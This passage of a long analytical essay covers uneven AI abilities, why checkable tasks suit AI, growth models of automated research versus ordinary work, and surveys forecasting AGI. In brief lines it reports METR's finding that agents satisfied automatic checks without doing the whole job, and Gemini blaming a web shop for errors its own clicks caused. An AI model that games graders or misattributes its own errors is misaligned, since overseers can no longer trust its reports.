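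This is less of a handicap in mathematics, where most of what earlier researchers learned is published and a proof contains everything needed to verify it. The harness can save notes for office work too, but the agent has to judge what to record. A remark in March about how a client likes its invoices may not seem important until the client returns in October.

### Small errors in long tasks

Long tasks also punish small error rates. If a job has n steps, each step has the same chance e of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result, then:

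chance of success = (1 − e)^n

A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it completes the job 90% of the time. An improvement that would barely change the score on a test of single steps more than doubles the number of finished jobs.

The formula assumes that nobody fixes the mistakes. If the system notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate falls to e × (1 − c):

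| Errors per step | Share noticed and repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% |
| 1% | Half | 61% |
| 1% | Nine in ten | 90% |
| 0.1% | None | 90% |
| 0.1% | Nine in ten | 99% |

Correcting nine out of ten errors therefore has the same effect as making a tenth as many. But a system has to recognise an error before it can fix it, and Gemini failed to do this when it wrongly attributed problems caused by its own clicks to the web shop. An error that crashes a program is easy to recognise, but the use of last year's prices in a budget can go unnoticed until someone who knows the new prices reads it.

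The Riemann proof shows how much checking matters. Its first version had 17 million lines of Lean. If Claude had written them unchecked, with an average of one fatal error per million lines, the chance of a correct proof would have been about 1 in 24 million. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so Claude could find the error and try again. A very long task can therefore succeed if errors are found quickly, while office tasks with far fewer steps can be riskier because their errors often go unnoticed.

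### Difficulty or checkability

The older forecasts were based on the idea that tasks that are harder for humans are generally harder for machines. The table compares how difficult tasks are with how easily someone can check the results.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | Proving the Riemann hypothesis: AI succeeded, with human guidance | Judging which research proposal is better: newer models score near chance or below |
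| **Routine** | Fixing a small bug in a program that has automatic tests: AI usually succeeds | Turning weeks of emails and meetings into a briefing: AI often falls short |

In these examples, checkability predicts AI performance better than how hard people find the task. AI does well in the left-hand column and badly in the right-hand one. The table is open to Narayanan's objection to Moravec, though, because someone chose the examples, and it is easy to find others that don't fit.

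Language models write fluent essays and letters, although no program can reliably tell a good letter from a dull one. Erdil would attribute this to data, since the models have far more writing to learn from than any person could read. AI also does badly at some tasks that software can check. Software grades every task in Agents' Last Exam, yet Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 38% of them.

That result is less puzzling if the grader runs only after the work is finished. An agent writing a Lean proof can run the checker after every step, but it can't check its work against a hidden grader. A check that is easy to run seems to help the AI only if the AI can use it while training or working.

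Difficulty still matters when answers can be checked. In September, OpenAI's agents worked on six prize problems and solved one, although a computer could have checked a proof of any of them.

### Testing the explanation

AI systems attempt proofs and office tasks under different conditions. OpenAI used thousands of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, while an agent on the Remote Labor Index delivers its work only once. The public also hears about successful proofs but seldom about failed attempts. Differences in the number of attempts and the amount of computing may therefore explain some of the gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in office work.

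Studies that change one thing at a time are more informative. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, by Melanie Mitchell, describes one by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models tested did substantially worse when such details were added. The arithmetic and the grading were the same, so the details must have caused the drop. Office files are full of irrelevant details too, but the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such details.

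ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra isolate the effect of memory within a task fairly well, because the same model did far better at the same games when the harness kept its earlier reasoning. They don't measure memory between jobs. METR varied the grading, and agents scored lower when graders judged the whole result, which suggests that an agent can learn to satisfy an automatic check without learning to do the whole job.

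Together these results support several of the proposed causes, but they don't show how much each contributes to failures at office work. A more direct experiment would give models one attempt at an open mathematical problem with no proof checker, and a hundred attempts at an office task with a program that flagged every unmet requirement. If checking and retrying explain most of the gap between mathematical and office performance, the gap should shrink under these conditions.

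Even that experiment would not fully separate the causes. Whoever wrote the checking program for the office task would first have to list all the requirements, including those managers normally leave unsaid. The AI would then have clearer goals as well as a checker, and either could be the reason for a better score.

### Whether "AGI" is still a useful term

People used to expect AI to improve more evenly, perhaps from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. In a 2026 essay, Toner argues that the choice of AGI definition would then have hardly mattered, because a machine would have met them all at about the same time. Progress has instead been uneven, so AI can meet some definitions well before others. By early 2026, serious people had announced AGI's arrival at least three times, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

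Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. People can agree on the direction of a cloud when they are far away from it, and in the same way "AGI" was a useful word for something much broader when all AI was narrow. Today's systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling far short of others, so one person may use the word for a chatbot with tools and another for a machine that could run civilisation without humans. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and now calls it "actively anti-helpful".

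She wants people to name the change they are worried about. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development can talk about fully automated AI research, and someone who expects mass unemployment can talk about AI that is as adaptable as humans. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, is more dismissive. In Scientific American, she calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that mental abilities can conflict, and gives the example of young children, who learn quickly but plan badly. If so, some unevenness is normal in any intelligence.

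The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies to Toner that a term naturally becomes vaguer as we get closer to what it describes. An earlier LessWrong post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, makes the same point by comparing AGI to a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can easily agree to buy plane tickets, but as the trip approaches, they have to decide whether they meant the city or the state, Brooklyn or Broadway, and finally which seats in which theatre.

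Irving's reply explains well why an old goal can suddenly seem ill-defined, so the confusion is no reason to think AGI is far away. But the post goes too far in treating disagreement as evidence that AGI is near, since philosophers have disagreed about justice for over two thousand years without getting noticeably closer to it.

The holiday comparison also works best when the possible destinations are close together. A group choosing between two Broadway theatres has nearly arrived whichever it picks, but if some of the travellers meant Buffalo, which is also in New York State, they still have about six hours of driving left. AGI is more like the second case because AI ability is uneven. A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be years away from doing the accounts at Georgetown.

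## Whether automating research or ordinary work matters more to the economy

People who care about AGI for its economic effects will want a definition that picks out the machine with the largest effects. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether that machine would automate research or ordinary work. Automating research could speed up invention in every industry, while automating ordinary work would cover a far larger share of what people are now paid to do.

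### PASTA and the growth equation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks research matters most. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), he describes a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He coined the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, since something narrower could change the world just as much. PASTA requires much more than proving theorems, because scientists also choose problems, build equipment and run experiments.

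The case for PASTA rests on models of long-run economic growth, in which new ideas depend on research effort and on the ideas people already have. In simplified form:

new ideas per year = c × R × A^(1 − β)

A is the stock of existing ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy. R is research effort, c is a constant, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

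g = c × R ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as the level of technology, A, rises. For most of history the number grew, because a more productive economy could feed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children.

Machine researchers could restore the loop, because a more productive economy can build more of them. Suppose R rises in proportion to A. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A makes growth 41% faster, so the next doubling takes 29% less time. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 14 and the third takes 10, and the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 68 years. No real economy could do that, but growth might speed up a great deal before something stopped it. If β is 1.5, each doubling instead takes 41% longer than the last.

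According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, many growth models predict growth of 20% a year or more if machines can do every task. But most economists who study AI leave out the possibility that AI will improve itself.

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, uses the same equation but gets steady growth. In this model, R is the computing power, or compute, devoted to science, and compute grows at a constant rate regardless of the rest of the economy. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, ideas grow by 5% a year (10 ÷ 2) and output by 15% (10 + 5). That would be extraordinarily fast, but the growth rate would not rise. The result depends on the assumption that compute grows at a constant rate. If new ideas also made chips cheaper to build, compute would grow faster and faster, and output could too.

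### The part that stays slow

Research can also get stuck on steps that no amount of intelligence speeds up, such as waiting for cells to grow. If a share b of research time stays as slow as before and everything else goes s times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ s)

When b, the share of research that isn't sped up, is a tenth, making the rest 10 times as fast speeds up research overall by a factor of 5.3, and making it 100 times as fast gives 9.2. Even if the rest took no time, research would go only ten times as fast, though that would still fit a decade of research into a year.

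A better researcher may need fewer slow steps, which could raise the limit. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human attempts by a factor of 2.3. If AI cut the slow tenth by the same factor, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 23.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for ordinary work

The leading argument for the other side is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all singled out science as a main way for AI to benefit people. Erdil and Barnett accept that a machine used only to automate research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they think it would be worth more doing other work.

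From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D and another 0.2 to public R&D, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from other sources such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends more on capital, about $5 trillion a year, than on private R&D, about $1 trillion.

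They also compare elasticities, which measure how much output rises when the economy uses 1% more of something. The elasticity for labour in general is about 0.6, which they put at roughly five times that for R&D. Using 10% more labour therefore raises output by about 6%, while 10% more R&D raises it by a little over 1%.

This comparison favours ordinary work less once cost is included. Erdil and Barnett also say that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so adding 10% to R&D labour costs much less than adding 10% to all labour. If it has a fifth of the effect for a twentieth of the cost, each extra dollar spent on R&D raises output about four times as much as a dollar spent on labour in general. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that if machine workers were scarce at first, they would add more to economic growth by doing research. Automating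 all the other work could still add more in total once there were enough machines.

In Restrepo's model, too, it is best to put extra compute into science early on, because new ideas make all later production more efficient. Companies might not do this, though. As Erdil and Barnett point out, a company that makes a discovery captures only part of the benefit, so it has less reason than society does to spend its machines' time on research.

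AI research could be an exception to the historical pattern, because better AI software could produce better AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Erdil and Barnett think this loop would have about an even chance of taking off if it needed only researchers. But researchers also need to run experiments on chips, which someone has to manufacture.

How soon the chips become a bottleneck depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrow the figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In a standard formula that gives equal weight to researchers and experiments, 0.7 means that unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of chips would raise research output only about fivefold. At 1 or above there would be no ceiling. Erdil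 and Barnett admit that their evidence here is poor, and manufacturing may be a bad guide to AI research.

They also doubt that AI will automate research first. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six, such as writing grant applications, needed just abstract reasoning. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They argue that by the time AI can do everything on such a list, it will already have taken over many routine jobs.

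An AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not refute Erdil and Barnett's argument, since a system can prove theorems without being able to prepare a tissue sample. But medical science supports their argument better than AI research does, because AI researchers do nearly all their work at a computer.

Erdil has a business interest in the question, as a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, expect the economy to double every year or two, but without an explosion in AI's own intelligence. Both sides therefore think growth could become explosive, but they disagree about what would cause it.

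### Replies to the essay

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated before most other office jobs. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them could save money even while the machines are expensive to run. Few laws require a human to do the job, and AI companies have years of records of their own staff doing it. Mistakes also matter less than in a field like surgery, because a research team can discard its bad ideas and keep the best one.

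The post adds that Erdil and Barnett discuss a feedback loop in software but overlook one in chip technology. AI that designed better chips would ease the compute limit on experiments. The post also suggests that research could matter more strategically even if ordinary work adds more to GDP. A government worried about its rivals might automate weapons research and chip design long before accountancy.

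A commenter on the post objects to measuring the benefits in money, arguing that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than it would add to GDP. The objection is strong for anyone who chooses a definition of AGI by its effects on people's lives, since a cheap pill that saved millions of people might add less to measured output than a new kind of office software.

When Barnett reposted *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on LessWrong, a reader made a similar point about curing disease and ageing. One of the two authors replied that technological progress needs much more than R&D, including infrastructure, tools and people to put inventions to use. That is a good reason not to credit researchers with a cure's whole value, but it does not make GDP a good measure of that value.

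In their essay, Erdil and Barnett had noted that software libraries and laboratory equipment automated parts of research without causing an explosion of progress. Another reader replied that human limits had remained, since a scientist takes 28 years to raise and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. Machines that replaced the scientist would remove those limits, although experiments would still take time.

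### Work that growth can do without

Restrepo's model is also about ordinary work. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which computers can do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute, however large. The model divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy keeps growing, and its price need not soar. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, design and customer support as examples, and adds that academic economics may be one too.

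As compute becomes abundant, machines take over all the bottleneck work, which growth depends on, because people could never do enough of it to keep up. Machines may leave some supplementary work to people. Many of the Remote Labor Index's projects involve design, so if Restrepo's examples of supplementary work are right, an AI could fail those projects without holding back growth much. But automating research would not be enough on its own, because even endless discoveries could not keep an economy growing if nobody could deliver goods.

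Wages stay above zero in this model, because compute is scarce and a worker saves some of it. They also have a ceiling:

highest wage = compute needed to replace the worker × value of a unit of compute

If it takes 10 units of compute to replace an hour of someone's work, and each unit produces $5 of output, no employer will pay more than $50 for that hour. Workers who do supplementary work earn less than that, since otherwise machines would replace them.

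Suppose there are 100 such workers, who together produce as much as 1,000 units of compute, and the economy also has 1,000 units of compute. The workers earn half of all income. When compute has grown to 99,000 units, output is 50 times as high and the workers still earn $50 an hour, but their share of income has fallen to 1%. The owners of the computers receive the rest.

Restrepo shows that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. If they did not, some of them could leave, set up an economy without AI and earn their old wages there. The argument assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were scarce too, the breakaway economy would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The result also applies only to workers' combined earnings, so some workers could lose a lot while others gained.

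The effect on workers also depends on what limits automation. If compute is the main constraint, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and software is the constraint, a breakthrough can automate a job almost overnight, and wages drop suddenly for people who have no other task to move to.

The most debatable assumption is that enough compute can make up for anything a machine lacks. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is always available and as good as a team of the world's best, and doubts that patients would insist on a human. Some might, and people do pay to see human athletes that machines could beat. If customers specifically want a human, no amount of compute can replace one, and the wage ceiling no longer applies to that work. This would also support Togelius's objection that people will keep finding work that machines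 cannot do.

### Workers and solvers

Restrepo's result is about the long run, when AI can do everything. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, study what happens to pay while AI is still better than people at some things and worse at others. In their model, workers attempt jobs and pass the problems they cannot solve to specialist solvers. AI can make the routine attempts and ask a person for help, or it can be the expert people consult.

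Each job requires two kinds of knowledge, and AI is stronger than people in one and weaker in the other. How better AI affects pay depends less on the AI's role than on which kind of knowledge improves and whether a person and an AI can combine partial answers. If they can, the AI might do the mathematics in a job while the person supplies knowledge of the client. Otherwise, asking for help is useful only when the helper can solve the whole problem alone.

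Suppose people can handle the mathematics in 20% of jobs and the client side in 80%, while AI can handle 90% and 40%. The two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and answering a request for help takes half as long as attempting a job. Ide and Talamàs's formulas then give these wages, measured in completed jobs:

| | Partial answers can be combined | Only complete answers help |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.13 | 0.29 |
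| AI's mathematics improves from 90% to 100% | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| AI's client knowledge improves from 40% to 60% | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Pay rises in both columns when AI gets better at what it already does well. In the first column, AI attempts the jobs and people help with the problems it can't solve. When AI improves at mathematics, people can solve more of the problems that reach them, so their pay rises. When it improves at understanding clients, their pay falls, because people are no longer needed for what they were good at.

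In the second column, people attempt the jobs and the AI helps. An AI with both kinds of knowledge can fix more of their failures, so pay rises even though the AI has become better at what people specialise in.

An AI that is brilliant at mathematics and bad at office work may therefore be better for wages than one with more even abilities, as long as people can combine their knowledge with it. AGI, in the sense of AI without gaps, would then be bad for wages. But Ide and Talamàs assume that everyone has the same skills and that machines are plentiful, and they do not measure which kind of teamwork is more common. Most real teamwork probably falls between the two kinds.

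### Evidence from the AI companies

Research inside AI companies is the best place to look for an early speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for each workday of human labour. The agents still needed a lot of steering. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

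OpenAI published new figures in November, in a second report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not be purely an improvement in ability.

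The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it does not mean that research goes 46% faster. Even if agents instantly did 46% of all research work, research would go less than twice as fast if people did the rest at their old pace. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If six people with agents can do as much as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents help substantially, though far less than PASTA would.

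Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

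The two statements can both be true. The News International describes self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which can be valuable without speeding up the whole process. The company also released several models in quick succession that autumn, but that does not necessarily mean progress was faster. The October finding is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark because it came from an assessment of the whole research process rather than an interview, but the finding may already be out of date.

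Progress shows signs of speeding up elsewhere. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss OpenAI's data on how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own code after pretraining alone. A measure of their prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A research speed-up could produce this curve, but so could larger training runs or better data, and progress at predicting one company's code may not carry over to other abilities.

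### The pace of institutions

Most of these arguments assume that the economy changes about as fast as AI's abilities allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject that assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, because both have to change how they work before they can benefit. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones.

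If they are right, a machine that met either a work-based or a discovery-based definition of AGI would not transform the economy on the day it arrived. The electric motor likewise took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would be useful whichever kind of machine came first.

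Their argument applies least to the AI companies themselves. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. Part of that increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, but few hospitals or government departments could change their habits so quickly. Research on AI could therefore speed up well before most other work. A drug that an AI designed in an afternoon would still need clinical trials, and doctors would then have to start prescribing it.

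## How the definition changes forecasts of when AGI arrives

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Sarma and colleagues give this example in their 2026 review of AGI forecasting. Computer scientists usually forecast when a system will first have an ability, while economists forecast when its effects will show up in the economy, which can be much later. Forecasts of ability alone can also differ by decades, sometimes just because the question was worded differently.

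### Every task or every occupation

The clearest evidence is an October 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Random groups of respondents each answered one of two versions of a question about when machines would outperform people at everything.

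One group of 1,714 respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

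Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Earlier rounds had produced the same kind of gap:

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
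| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Taken literally, the forecast dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every job, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. A difference in caution between the groups is unlikely to explain the order, because the groups were random.

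Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the two versions of the question. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to go. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also say that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

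Physical work is probably not the main reason. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or science (77). No manual trade was in the top five categories.

The questions about particular jobs are a better explanation, because thinking about a surgeon's whole day brings to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Another survey result fits this explanation, since a specific example again produced a later date than the general phrase. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is three years later than they expected machines to be able to do every task, which would include mathematics.

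The later date was no more accurate, though. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 24 years ahead of the forecast.

Even the format of the answer changed the forecasts. People who named a year for each probability gave "every task" a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who named a probability for each year gave it the same chance within 34 years.

The 2023 survey was still the latest large one of its kind when Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026. Its forecasts are dated, because respondents made them before AI agents could do hours of work on their own. People still quote them, sometimes with the wrong definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as requiring deployment, although the question asked only about feasibility. They also once pair the 2047 date with an older survey's wording, about machines that can do "most human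 professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower standard than the one respondents were given for 2047, which was doing every task better and more cheaply than humans.

"High-level machine intelligence" is a different measure from "human-level machine intelligence", though they share initials. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the latter as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports a median arrival date of 2030. Leaving out physical tasks should make the date earlier, but the respondents were also different and had seen newer AI, so the definition may explain only part of the 17-year difference between the two forecasts.

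### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of this vagueness by listing tests that a system must pass. It has a weaker and a stronger question about AGI, each with more than 1,800 forecasters. Anthony (2020) opened the weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. The stronger one is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

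| Question | Test | What it mainly tests | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Pass for human in a typed chat, at the standard of an old Turing-test contest | Ordinary ability | Yes, by GPT-4.5 |
| Weaker | Work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences | Ordinary ability | Yes, by GPT-3 |
| Weaker | Beat three-quarters of students at the mathematics in the SAT, an American school exam | School problem-solving | Yes, by GPT-4 |
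| Weaker | Learn a classic Atari game from the screen | Learning | Not as of February 2026 |
| Stronger | Pass for human for two hours with judges trying to expose it | Ordinary ability | No accepted result |
| Stronger | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions | Ordinary physical skill | No accepted result |
| Stronger | Average 90% on exam questions in dozens of subjects | Specialist knowledge | Probably within reach |
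| Stronger | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Professional skill | Probably within reach |

Ethan Mollick counted the three passes, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). A different model achieved each one, but both questions require a single system to pass every test. A current model could probably repeat all three, and GPT-6 Astra has learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, so the Atari test may remain unpassed mainly because nobody has run it under the right conditions.

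That would also explain why the weaker forecast has hardly moved. Metaculus put its median at 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and at 3 September 2027 in the second half of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the stronger forecast's median moved from June 2033 to November 2030, and by early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030. In 2020 it had been about 2070.

Neither question requires a discovery or a day's paid work, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not satisfy any part of either. The tests closest to hard problem-solving are the programming problems and the school mathematics, and many people can do both. Manifold, a betting site, has a copy of one of the questions under the same title, and its rules specify that at least some humans can complete each test.

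Sarma and colleagues think Metaculus's rules set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, which would make its dates too early for anyone using a stricter definition. Most of the tests do set a lower bar, but the model car test can set a higher one because it requires controlling a robot. A system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot would fail the stronger question, so someone could expect such a system in 2027 and still agree with Metaculus's forecast of 2030.

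### Disagreement about the same event

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses one of the most detailed work-based definitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against people's performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

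The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century moves the date with even odds to the late 2050s. (The article also has a footnote that sums up the definition as beating "top human performance", which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.)

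In most respects this definition is easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply". It leaves out physical work and a tenth of the tasks in each job, and it allows the machine to cost more than a person. Yet the panel gave a later date than the AI researchers had given in 2023, after more than two years of rapid progress. The difference in definitions can't explain the later date, so the two groups probably had different views about AI.

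Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. In one of their examples, a 2025 survey asked the same panel for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a question that doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. A quarter of the experts gave 81%, while another quarter gave only 30%.

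It is also hard to tell from people's short-term forecasts whose date for AGI to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can therefore agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will follow.

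Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared short-term forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to suspect that the panel's 2050 forecast is too late, but people who underestimated progress on benchmarks may not have underestimated how soon AI will be able to do whole occupations.

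### Coding, research and general work

Sarma and colleagues list eight targets that forecasters use. They range from matching the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, to "transformative AI", which changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The list also includes automating scientific research and AI development.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used to be best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The forecasters' median estimates were later, because they also saw a substantial chance that AGI would take much longer.

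The group now forecasts several milestones, and defines two of them by what an AI company would rather give up:

- With an **Automated Coder**, the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a **Superhuman AI Researcher**, it would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**, or TED-AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

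TED-AI is the broadest of the three milestones and includes the ability to learn new skills. It could do nearly all work that people can do remotely, from proving theorems to filing expense claims. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive while AI is still bad at much of that work.

Separate milestones let forecasters use different evidence for each. For coding, the group at first relied on METR's time horizon for software tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from faster progress, but Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one, at 80% success. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

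By August the group was less satisfied with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies and project that speedup forward.

The most important new evidence about research was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the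 chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. People who expect general expert-level AI to take much longer usually argue that the difficult step comes afterwards, because AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes the opposite view that a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly build better AI and so lead to TED-AI. Mowshowitz is still a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project, and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

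Tadepalli is right about what METR's evidence covers. Feedback is also much slower in many other fields than in AI research. A superhuman researcher might find ways to learn from much less data, which would shorten the delay, but nobody has shown that yet. Someone could therefore accept the group's forecast for AI research and still expect AGI, defined as a machine that can do most people's jobs, to be decades away.

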